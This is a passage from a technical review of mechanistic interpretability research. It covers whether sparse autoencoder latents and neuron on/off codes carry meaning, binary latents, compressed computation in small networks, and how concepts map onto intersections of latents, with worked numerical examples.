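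These tests favor an encoder that works like clustering, because the concepts were mutually exclusive and each input belonged to one cluster. A sentence, by contrast, can be in French, about cooking and sarcastic at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that SpaDE is the best encoder overall. Its latents can also become too specialized, and in the plane it split one cluster in two. Zhang and colleagues found that competition between latents helps even without prototypes. They compared ReLU and TopK autoencoders on ten classes of images and five star ratings of reviews. For 12 of these 15 concepts, the best match overall was a single TopK latent. Competition with other latents gives it boundaries that it would not have on its own.

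### The same network under different regions

An encoder's boundaries do not have to coincide with any change in the network. In the example with three latents and K = 1, the active latent switches from 3 to 1 at x₁ = 2/3 as the input moves from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0). If no neuron in the network's next layer switches on or off between these points, that layer applies the same affine map along the whole path. Lowering the third latent's bias would move the autoencoder's boundary without changing the network.

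Training the autoencoder has the same effect on a larger scale. Hindupur and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points found very different concepts. The network was the same each time, so differences between the resulting regions cannot come from differences in what it computes. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which latents for a transformer with random weights got automated interpretability scores very similar to those for a trained one.

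Curved features may explain part of this instability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B places ages, temperatures and colors along curves and surfaces. An autoencoder can represent such a curve with a small group of latents that are all active along its whole length, with their magnitudes giving the position. It can also tile the curve with latents that are each active on one stretch, so that the set of active latents gives the position. Many tilings reconstruct the curve equally well, so separate training runs can settle on different ones.

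In tests on artificial data with known curves, Bhalla and colleagues found that 512 latents came closest to the first solution when about four were active per input, and that representations got worse with fewer or more. On real activations, autoencoders mixed the two solutions, with redundant latents that covered overlapping stretches of a curve. Controlling a model through one of these latents is risky because increasing it moves the activation vector in a straight line, which leaves the curve.

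## Dispute: is the content in the on/off code or in the magnitudes?

An autoencoder can record a position on a curve by which latents are active or by how strongly they are active. The same choice exists for a network's own neurons. Researchers have tested how much the on/off code can do alone by removing the magnitudes. Göring and colleagues removed them from image classifiers and concluded that the code may be the natural unit for analyzing such networks. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed them from the latents of autoencoders for language models and advised against doing so for most purposes. The classifiers had to produce a class label, while the autoencoders had to reconstruct a vector.

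### Codes as hashes

A hash code is a short string of bits that a computer uses to look up an item. Some hashing methods give similar items similar codes, so a computer can find near matches by comparing bits. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that the activation patterns of ordinary image classifiers work like this, although nobody trained the networks for it. Almost every training image had its own pattern, and images of the same class had similar patterns.

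To measure the similarity, they used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the training images with the most similar codes and picks their most common label. With codes from five convolutional networks, it classified 98.6 to 99.5% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs in ten classes, it reached only about 50% with codes from simple feedforward networks, but the networks' own accuracy was about the same.

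A unique code for each image doesn't show that the code captures the image's class. An untrained network also gave nearly every MNIST image its own pattern, but those patterns were a poor guide to the class. In a trained network, the first layer's code distinguished almost every image but predicted the class badly. The last layer gave more images the same code, and that code predicted the class about as well as the whole network's code. If most training images are alone in their activation regions, no single region stands for a class. The information about the class is in which codes are similar to each other.

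### Nearest neighbors in 540 networks

Göring and colleagues extended this test to more architectures and to smooth activation functions. They write each neuron's output as a sign times a magnitude. For a ReLU neuron, the sign is +1 when the neuron is on and −1 when it is off, so the signs are the activation pattern. For GELU, SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1), the sign shows whether the neuron's input was positive. Their classifier uses only the signs in the last hidden layer, and labels each image by a vote among the 15 training images with the most similar signs.

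They trained 540 models, including feedforward networks, vision transformers and ResNets (convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input). The models covered four activation functions, three datasets and five training set sizes. The vote was about as accurate as the network itself across all of these. In another 353 networks, all with SiLU and trained on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the vote and the network was large for narrow or shallow networks and fell below 3 percentage points once they were wide and deep enough.

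The gap compares only error rates, so a small gap does not show that the vote and the network give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on as many as 40%. The gap also does not always shrink as the network gets wider. In a check on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the vote came within about 1 point of a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, but fell about 5 points short of one with eight layers of 1,024. Göring and colleagues say that the wider network is near the transition to the region with small gaps, but this does not explain why the narrower one had a smaller gap.

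A label for one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, and the on/off code of a 1,024-neuron layer has 1,024. A wide layer's code nearly determines the direction of its input, so the magnitudes can be redundant for someone who reads the code, even if the network uses them.

### Why width favors the code

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. For a ReLU layer, let hⱼ be the output of neuron j, wⱼ its weight for the class in question, and μⱼ its average output over the inputs that turn it on. The logit is then

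b + Σ wⱼμⱼ + Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − μⱼ),

where both sums run over the neurons that are on. The part b + Σ wⱼμⱼ depends only on the code, and Göring and colleagues call it the sign-only logit. The remainder is the residual. Suppose a neuron's average output is 2, its current output is 2.6 and its weight for "cat" is 0.5. It adds 1.3 to the logit for "cat", of which 1 belongs to the sign-only part and 0.3 to the residual.

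Dropping the residual changes the network's answer only if the residual is larger than the winning class's lead in the sign-only logits. If each of d neurons contributes m to that lead on average, the lead is md. If the neurons' deviations from their averages are independent and contribute about σ each, they partly cancel, and the residual is only about σ√d. The ratio of lead to residual therefore grows as √d. With m = 0.1 and σ = 1, a layer of 100 neurons has a lead of 10 and a residual of about 10, while a layer of 10,000 has a lead of 1,000 and a residual of about 100.

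Width helps only if the neurons already lean towards the winning class, which requires depth. With one hidden layer, the ratio stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 neurons, while in wide, deep feedforward networks with SiLU it reached about 10. Göring and colleagues prove that, for C classes, the share of inputs on which the sign-only classifier disagrees with the network is at most C − 1 times the average of 1/ratio². With ten classes, this bound is 9% if the ratio is 10 on every input, but it rises to an uninformative 100% if the ratio is 3. In the wide, deep networks, they measured disagreement on less than 10% of inputs.

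The argument fails if the deviations rise and fall together, because they then add up instead of canceling. The average absolute correlation between neurons' deviations was at most 0.10 in networks up to 256 neurons wide, but it reached about 0.6 in some networks with widths of 512 or more. Göring and colleagues attribute the higher correlations to neurons that are almost always on or almost always off.

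Some changes shared by all units do not harm a classifier. If every output in the last layer doubles, the classifier usually picks the same class, but a reconstruction that misses the doubling has an error half as long as the doubled vector.

### Flipped signs and random magnitudes

A code that predicts the label could still be a by-product of the computation. To test this, Göring and colleagues altered signs and magnitudes inside feedforward networks trained on SVHN and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with four activation functions for each type of network. In one experiment, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen neurons in every hidden layer and kept the magnitudes. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, in all eight networks.

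The other experiment replaced the magnitudes with random positive numbers but gave each neuron the sign it had in an undisturbed run on the same image. With every magnitude random, the ResNets still classified 93 to 95% of images correctly. The feedforward networks' accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points with tanh, 32 with SiLU, 34 with GELU and 36 with ReLU.

Göring and colleagues explain the ranking by symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a sign with a typical magnitude is a fair substitute for a tanh output. The other functions lack this symmetry. One measure of the asymmetry is the average of a function's outputs at 1 and −1, which is 0 for tanh, 0.23 for SiLU, 0.34 for GELU and 0.50 for ReLU. These values put the functions in the same order as their accuracy losses, but they match the sizes of the losses poorly. SiLU is less than half as asymmetric as ReLU but lost nearly as much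 accuracy.

Much of the contrast between the two experiments comes from their design, so it is weaker evidence for the code than it appears. Flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's output changes 2 to −2, a value the neuron never produces, whereas switching the neuron off would give 0. If the neuron is already off, flipping the sign leaves its output at 0. The experiment therefore never turns on a neuron that was off, and it feeds the next layer values that never occurred in training.

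The damage from flips also compounds across layers. Reversing one in five contributions to a weighted sum leaves, on average, 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of it. If six layers each did only this, about 5% of the original signal would remain. The magnitude experiment prevents this buildup by restoring the original signs at every layer.

Those restored signs contain information about magnitudes. Suppose two neurons' outputs (h₁, h₂) are (2, 1) for one image and (1, 2) for another. The pattern is 11 both times, but a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) is on for the first image and off for the second. Copying that neuron's sign from an undisturbed run therefore restores information about which output was larger, which the experiment was supposed to remove.

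When all the magnitudes are random, the last hidden layer's output is its original signs times noise, regardless of the earlier layers. The result shows that the output weights can recover the label from those signs, but not that the network could compute the signs without magnitudes. Göring and colleagues explain that they hold the signs fixed because random magnitudes would otherwise change the signs in later layers.

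Their formula gives an inactive ReLU neuron a negative random output instead of 0, because the neuron's sign is −1. This flaw may account for some of the 36-point loss, and the on/off code might do better in a test that left inactive neurons at 0.

Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNets' resistance to adding each block's input to its output, which preserves the signs. There may also be a simpler cause. A ResNet applies each filter at many positions in the image and averages the results before the output layer. Much of the noise cancels in that average, and the result depends mostly on the share of positions where the filter was on, which is a graded quantity.

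Göring and colleagues also tested whether a network needs similar on/off codes for images of the same class in order to generalize. They added a training penalty for overlap between those images' sets of active neurons. A feedforward network with SiLU still learned 97% of its training images, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 40%, from just over 80% with ordinary training. This links shared codes to generalization, but the penalty also affects directions. Two ReLU outputs that share no active neurons are perpendicular, so reducing overlap between the codes also pushes the activation vectors apart. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may change other properties correlated with the code.

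All these networks classify small images. Göring and colleagues leave language models and the prediction of continuous values to later work.

### Latents that can only be 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues describe an ordinary latent that responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, and to many other kinds of text below that. They worried that autoencoders encode uninterpretable information in the exact magnitude of each latent. To prevent this, they assigned a value of 1 to every latent selected by a TopK encoder. The reconstruction is then a sum of the selected dictionary vectors, each at a fixed length.

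Most of the experiments used transcoders, which have the same parts as an autoencoder but predict the output of a language model's feedforward block from the block's input. In automated tests based on written descriptions of the latents, the binary latents for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, scored at least as well as continuous ones in every layer and at every sparsity level. But their reconstructions were less accurate, and substituting them for the model's own activations raised its prediction loss more.

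Binary transcoders also had more latents that were active very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than 10%. The very frequent latents tended to have low interpretability scores, but a plain average obscures this because it counts every latent equally. Suppose 99 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.89, but an average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.40. With this weighting, continuous latents scored slightly higher than binary ones.

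This reversal did not recur in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. One of the two tests there, detection, asks whether a passage activates the latent. The other, fuzzing, asks whether a highlighted token does. The scores are F1 values:

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.84 | 0.67 |
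| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These figures come from a single training run of each kind, while the smaller model's results are averages over three runs. Even so, these figures make it doubtful that frequent latents always cancel out the gain in interpretability.

Quirke and colleagues also tested sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognize a concept in a text from a few latents. They ran it before and after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions:

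| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

They write that the binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards, but their figures contradict this. Binary transcoders led in the same three layers and trailed in layer 0 both before and after fine-tuning. Their average across layers was also higher both times, at 69.0 versus 67.3 before fine-tuning and 69.5 versus 67.6 after it. As with the image classifiers, a code without magnitudes did well when the task was to produce a label.

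Discarding the magnitudes after an autoencoder has been trained is riskier, because its dictionary was not trained to work without them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) set each latent's highest activation in a text to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. Classifiers that used these bits did worse than those that used the original values, although Gallifant and colleagues had earlier found that the same step helped.

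### Are the frequent latents unavoidable?

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they cannot prove, that the information they removed from weak activations reappeared in the very frequent latents, and that some polysemanticity cannot be eliminated. Frequent latents are not necessarily a defect, however. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defends latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary autoencoders.

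A different training method may avoid latents that are active very often. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a latent to 1 whenever its reading is zero or higher, with no fixed number of active latents. Their training penalty, which applies to batches of activation vectors, favors latents whose states are easy to predict and vary independently of one another. They report no very frequent latents in two Llama models, and their method found more interpretable latents than the other designs did in four of the five layers tested.

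That result is hard to compare with Quirke and colleagues' firing rates. Cho and colleagues judge how strongly a binary latent is active by how unusual its state is, so a latent that is nearly always on rarely counts as strongly active. In all five layers, the average interpretability score was also lower than for TopK autoencoders, and the reconstruction loss was 1.25 to 2 times as high, though Cho and colleagues describe the loss as similar to that of other designs.

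### Quantities that need more than one bit

A binary latent can only add its vector or leave it out, so representing a graded property takes several of them. Suppose a property varies along one direction in whole steps from 0 to 15. One continuous latent can represent it, and so can four binary latents with vectors of lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. For instance, 13 is 8 + 4 + 1. But the latent with length 1 is then on for every odd value, which is unlikely to be a concept anyone would look for. If every token has the property and all values are equally common, each of the four latents is on half the time. This could explain some of Quirke and colleagues' frequent, meaningless latents. With fifteen vectors of length 1, each latent could have a clear meaning, such as "at least 6", but the property would take fifteen latents instead of one.

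Cho and colleagues combined groups of binary latents into numbers before decoding. In one layer of Llama 3.2-1B, groups of four reduced the reconstruction loss from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. They infer that single bits had split graded properties into pieces, and that grouping the bits recombined them. The grouped version also had four times as many bits for the same number of dictionary vectors, so the extra capacity may explain some of the improvement. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous latents, because some concepts are graded and others are not.

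Networks use graded quantities in their own computations too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which left few enough connections to trace. One model's task was to close a list with either one bracket or two. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and writes the result to a single coordinate, whose magnitude represents how deeply the list is nested. A later head makes the model output two brackets only if that magnitude exceeds a threshold.

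In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. The coordinate is positive in both cases, so its sign cannot distinguish a flat list from a nested one. Two opening brackets in twenty tokens give 0.1 again, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that their model made this mistake on long lists, and that the errors followed the magnitude of the coordinate. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

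They also tried restricting every unit in their models to two values, and they list as a limitation that some units carry information in their magnitudes. In the bracket circuit, one bit is enough to record the final choice between two options, but the model needs a magnitude to compute that bit. An on/off code can therefore be enough to give a class label but not to reconstruct the activations or represent the graded quantities behind the label.

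## Dispute: do trained networks compute with shared gates?

A layer's weights and its input's features determine its activation pattern even if the weights are random, so explaining patterns by features is useful only if the neurons follow rules that people can state. In the universal-AND construction, for example, a neuron turns on when at least two of its features are present. But Hänni and colleagues designed the construction's weights by hand. Researchers have tested whether training produces anything similar, though almost entirely in small networks with one hidden layer.

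### What random weights already do

One could train a linear classifier, or probe, to read "feature 1 AND feature 2" from a trained network's activations. Success would show little about what the network learned, because Hänni and colleagues prove that such probes also exist for random networks. Their theorem covers a layer with no biases and normally distributed random weights. The layer's input has one coordinate for each of m true-or-false features, few of which are present at once. If the width is at least 1/ε² times some power of log m, then almost certainly every pair of features has a linear probe that gives its AND to within ε.

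An example with four neurons shows why. Their weights on features 1 and 2 are 1 or −1, in every combination, and the reading is half of (first − second − third + fourth).

| Features present | Weights (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a wide random layer, each pair of features divides the neurons into these four groups, with about a quarter in each. The reading adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If feature 2 is absent, the sign of its weight doesn't affect a neuron's output, so the two halves cancel on average. If both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the same-sign neurons have the larger total output.

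The other features and the variation in weight sizes add noise, which shrinks as 1/√d in a layer of d neurons. When the two features present are not the pair in question, the typical error is about 0.14 with 1,000 neurons and 0.04 with 10,000. The scale of the reading also depends on how many features are present. A reading that averages 1 when only the pair is present averages about 0.5 when three other features are also present, so the proof sketch has to set the scale for a particular number of features.

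The theorem may explain why Samuel Marks found in 2024 that probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. XOR is a weighted sum of the two features and their AND, so probes can read it wherever they can read those three, even if the model doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues therefore advise caution about how many autoencoder latents a model uses. Intervening on the activations, or tracing the weights from a feature to the output, gives better evidence of use.

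### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to train a network with too few neurons for its task. They used the network to test a method for splitting weights into components that each do one job. The test required more jobs than neurons, so they trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix first embedded the features in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection added the embedded input to the neurons' output, so the target for each feature was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

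A simple solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, but Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question and used a separate name, "compressed computation".

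Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative. The residual connection therefore delivers each feature together with roughly 3% of every other active feature, and the neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

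ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections. The second term is linear and has nothing to do with computing 100 ReLUs.

When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. They also took a network trained with M and continued its training without M. Its loss immediately went back to that of the simple solution, which suggests that M does more than help training find a good solution. Finally, they tried random matrices with larger and smaller entries. The loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, which is roughly the size the original embedding produces, then rose again.

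The explanation is incomplete. The network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs, without error bars. Still, it is clear enough that for M = 0, when the network had only the 100 ReLUs to compute, training under squared error did not produce a solution that shared the neurons. This does not settle whether a good shared solution exists.

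### A change of loss function

Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim (an author of all three papers in this dispute) found that trained networks can compute with shared gates when trained on a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and minimized the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, so the squared loss favors ignoring a feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the fourth-power loss favors sharing.

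Each of the 100 features was active on 2% of inputs. Under squared error, training again solved half the features and dropped the rest. Under fourth-power error, training solved all of them about equally well, and the simple solution's loss was 28 times the trained network's. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error just as evenly.

The input weights of the new network cluster near 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To test whether a codeword identifies its feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature always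 had the largest output.

The large weights are all similar in size, so the transplant mostly moves similar numbers to new positions. It shows that position determines which feature the network outputs, at least when one feature is active. It does not show that the on/off pattern is enough for the task, because the network must also output the feature's value. Halving an input leaves the pattern unchanged, since the layer has no biases, so the magnitudes carry that value.

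An input of −1 turns the feature's own neurons off, and the small negative weights turn most of the others on, with activations of about 0.02. The codewords show up in the activation pattern only if we ignore these tiny activations.

The particular codewords hardly affect the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from their own codes, using only three adjustable numbers: a large weight, a small weight and an output scale. The best code gave every feature five neurons, used all neurons equally often and kept the overlaps small. Its loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.13 times for the trained network's own codewords, simplified in the same way. The rest of the gap comes from variation in the trained network's individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain only in part. Interference also affects the trained network, whose outputs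 are about 19% too small, which reduces leakage into the many absent features.

The neurons here are shared, but they act like OR gates rather than the AND gates of the universal-AND construction. They have no negative bias, so any one of a neuron's 11 or so features can switch it on. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the resemblance to that construction "suggestive rather than exact".

They point to a similar result in Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026). Gibson's small network receives several tokens, each with a random positive strength, and must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. A Bloom filter is a data structure that stores a set by switching on a few fixed bits for each member. If one token has bits 1 and 4 and another has bits 2 and 4, storing both switches on bits 1, 2 and 4. A third token with bits 1 and 2 then looks present even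 though it was not stored.

Like a Bloom filter, Gibson's trained network assigns each token a set of neurons and makes false-positive errors. Its hidden layer also evens out activation strengths, leaving something close to a list of which bits are on. The task only requires detecting whether a token is present, and the network's solution is much closer to a pure on/off code than in the ReLU task. Gibson does not fully explain the weights and says there is no evidence of Bloom filters in large language models.

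### Dense gates for universal AND

Neither task requires computing ANDs, but Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on universal AND. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 true-or-false inputs, with exactly three true at a time. A linear readout had to give the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. In most pairs neither input is true, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the cases with none, one and both true count equally.

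Training did not produce the sparse connections of the universal-AND construction. It connected every neuron to every feature, with weights that took only two values per neuron. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the others, in no discernible order. For any pair of features, the neurons again form four groups. Newgas illustrates their outputs with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the other features:

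| Features present | Weights (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.1) | (−0.25, −0.25) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reading is 4 × (first − second − third + fourth), with the same signs as in the random layer. The on/off code would also work, because counting every positive output as 1 and dropping the factor of 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.

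With these values and at most three features present, each neuron also acts as a gate that is on only if none of its 25 negatively weighted features is present. In the universal-AND construction, by contrast, a neuron is on only if at least two of its features are present.

Newgas estimates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the variance of the noise in a reading is proportional to s²/d for the dense trained circuit and s/√d for the sparse construction, where s is the number of features present. Newgas does not prove the approximations behind this estimate. By this estimate, the dense circuit is less noisy when few features are present and the layer is wide, because each reading averages over all the neurons. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors spreading a computation across many neurons. With ten or more features present, training often failed to find the circuit,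 especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks instead output about 0.4 for each member of the pair that was present.

The first layer may not have had to learn much of this. Newgas froze that layer at random weights and trained only the readout, which developed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas accepts that one could read the result as showing that a linear readout can approximate any Boolean function of sparse true-or-false features if they lie along sufficiently random directions. On that reading, most of the specific knowledge is in the readout, which has a separate set of 1,000 weights for each pair.

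### Codes in the signs of the weights

A network with a single output has no large readout to select the ANDs. Adler and colleagues trained such networks and looked for the gates in the weights, without recording activations. They call this combinatorial interpretability because it uses mainly the signs of the weights. In their first example, a network with 16 hidden neurons receives 16 inputs grouped into eight pairs, and it must output "true" if both members of any pair are present.

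Among the neurons that push the output towards "true", the two inputs of each pair have almost identical columns in the weight matrix. The matrix looks disordered if the paired columns are not side by side or the other neurons are included. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and these neurons have negative biases, as AND gates should. Neurons that push towards "false" tend to give the two inputs opposite signs, so they respond when only one of the pair is present.

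Adler and colleagues also used the weights to infer the formula a network had been trained on. For each input, they found the other input whose weights had the most similar pattern of absolute values, and guessed that the two formed a pair. In networks trained on enough data to make few errors, this recovered nearly the whole formula. The recovery is better evidence of use than a probe gives, because these weights lead to the network's only output. But the method relies on knowing that the formula consists of separate pairs.

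A larger experiment compared trained weights with random ones. The formulas had 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four out of 32 inputs, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. A neuron codes for a clause if it pushes towards "true" and has positive weights for all four of the clause's inputs. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 coding neurons. Random signs would give each clause about two, since half the neurons would push towards "true" and one in 16 of those would have positive weights for all four inputs.

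As the number of clauses grew, the codes eventually stopped fitting in the network. Suppose half of a network's j neurons push towards "true", and half of each such neuron's 32 weights are positive. That makes 8j positive weights. If each coding neuron uses four of them for a clause and the overlap is small, k clauses get 2j/k coding neurons each on average. This average falls to two when there are as many clauses as neurons, and errors began to appear at about that point in all three sizes of network. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks switched to another method once the codes no longer fitted.

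This is good evidence for shared gates but poor evidence for superposition, since the networks began to fail just as the clauses came to outnumber the neurons. Adler and colleagues say that they do not really achieve superposition here. In the example with eight pairs, one neuron per pair would have been enough, but training still spread each pair over several neurons. They suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find a solution with overlapping codes because there are many more of these than solutions without overlap.

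Adler and colleagues found the same kind of code in a task that resembles vision. A network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons had to detect four consecutive ones in its input. On average, about 13 neurons coded for each of the 125 possible positions. Adler and colleagues then wrote a simple decoder that used only these neurons' activations and the codes from the weights. The decoder gave the right yes-or-no answer on about 93% of inputs, compared with about 99% for the network. It also listed exactly the right positions on 83% of inputs, although the network had not been trained to report positions.

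### Beyond small networks

All of these trained networks spread each feature or clause over several neurons and used each neuron for several features or clauses. But the rules the neurons follow differ with the task and the loss function. They resemble OR in the ReLU task, "none of these" in universal AND, and AND in Adler and colleagues' formulas. Codes can therefore be reduced to features in each case, but no single construction predicts what the codes will look like.

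The first obstacle in a language model is that nobody knows the features. Adler and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they passed the inputs through a random embedding before the first layer. The weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the embedding matrix made the codes visible again. A deeper layer has no known embedding matrix, so Adler and colleagues suggest using the decoder of a sparse autoencoder instead, though they do not test this.

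The available evidence from large models is indirect. Borobia and colleagues cite another 2026 paper by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which reports signs of error correction for specific features when researchers disturb a language model's activations. Deep networks of shared gates would need such correction, but a network that only stored its features in superposition could also benefit from it, so finding error correction does not show that a model computes with shared gates.

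The second obstacle is that many features may not be binary. Hänni and colleagues also consider it open whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse. Adler and colleagues speculate that soft versions of Boolean formulas are central to many complex computations, but nearly all their tests use inputs that are 0 or 1. The main exception is the ReLU task, where both features and outputs are graded. Its solution uses a code to identify the active feature and magnitudes to represent the value, so a list of gates would describe how the network identifies the feature but not how it computes the value.

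## Dispute: is a concept one latent or an intersection of several?

In the small networks that learned to share neurons, only a group of neurons could identify a feature or a clause. Sparse autoencoders should make such groups unnecessary by giving each concept its own latent. This can work only for concepts that a single flat boundary separates from everything else, because a ReLU latent is active on one side of such a boundary. To detect any other concept, a researcher would have to look at several latents together.

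### Concepts as sets

Zhang and colleagues treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. The concept "tench" (a fish) is the set of photos that show one, and a latent corresponds to the set of inputs that activate it. The question is then how well the sets match. With three latents, A, B and C, they would distinguish these sets:

| Set | Condition | Patterns it includes |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | A is on | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
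| One full pattern | A and B are on, C is off | 110 |
| A group, jointly active | A and B are on | 110, 111 |

In an autoencoder with thousands of latents, the inputs that activate one latent may cover several unrelated concepts, while a full pattern specifies whether each latent is on or off and may fit only a few inputs. The joint set of a chosen group of latents is between these in size. It is the intersection of the sets of inputs that activate each member, so adding a latent to the group can shrink it but never enlarge it.

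There is some evidence that full patterns are a poor guide to meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares texts by the overlap between their sets of active latents. These sets formed meaningful clusters, but their overlap matched human concepts less well than cosine similarity did. Changes in the set of active latents also did not track controlled changes to a text's meaning.

### When one boundary is enough

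Zhang and colleagues prove when a concept can have a ReLU latent or group of its own. The answer depends on convex hulls. In the plane, the convex hull of a set is the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. One ReLU latent can separate a concept from the other data exactly when the concept's hull and the hull of the other data do not meet. A finite group can do so exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other data. (In both conditions, the other data include their limit points.)

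Picture five concepts in the plane, each a tight cluster. One is at the origin and the others surround it at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The central cluster lies inside the hull of the others, so no single latent can isolate it, just as none could isolate the inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment. Two latents are enough, however:

| Cluster | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 + x₁ + x₂ | Both on? |
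|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 3 | no |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 3 | no |
| (−2, 0) | 3 | −1 | no |
| (0, −2) | 3 | −1 | no |

Each latent is on for three clusters, so it looks polysemantic. If the clusters are equally large, each latent alone has an F1 of 0.5 for the central cluster, while requiring both latents to be on gives an F1 of 1.

Suppose the four outer clusters form a single concept, like a ring. A latent's reading at the origin is the average of its readings at these four points, so any latent that is on at all four is also on at the origin. An intersection of ReLU latents that includes all four clusters therefore includes the center too. A rule that accepts a point when either of two latents is on would work, with one latent for the upper right and another for the lower left.

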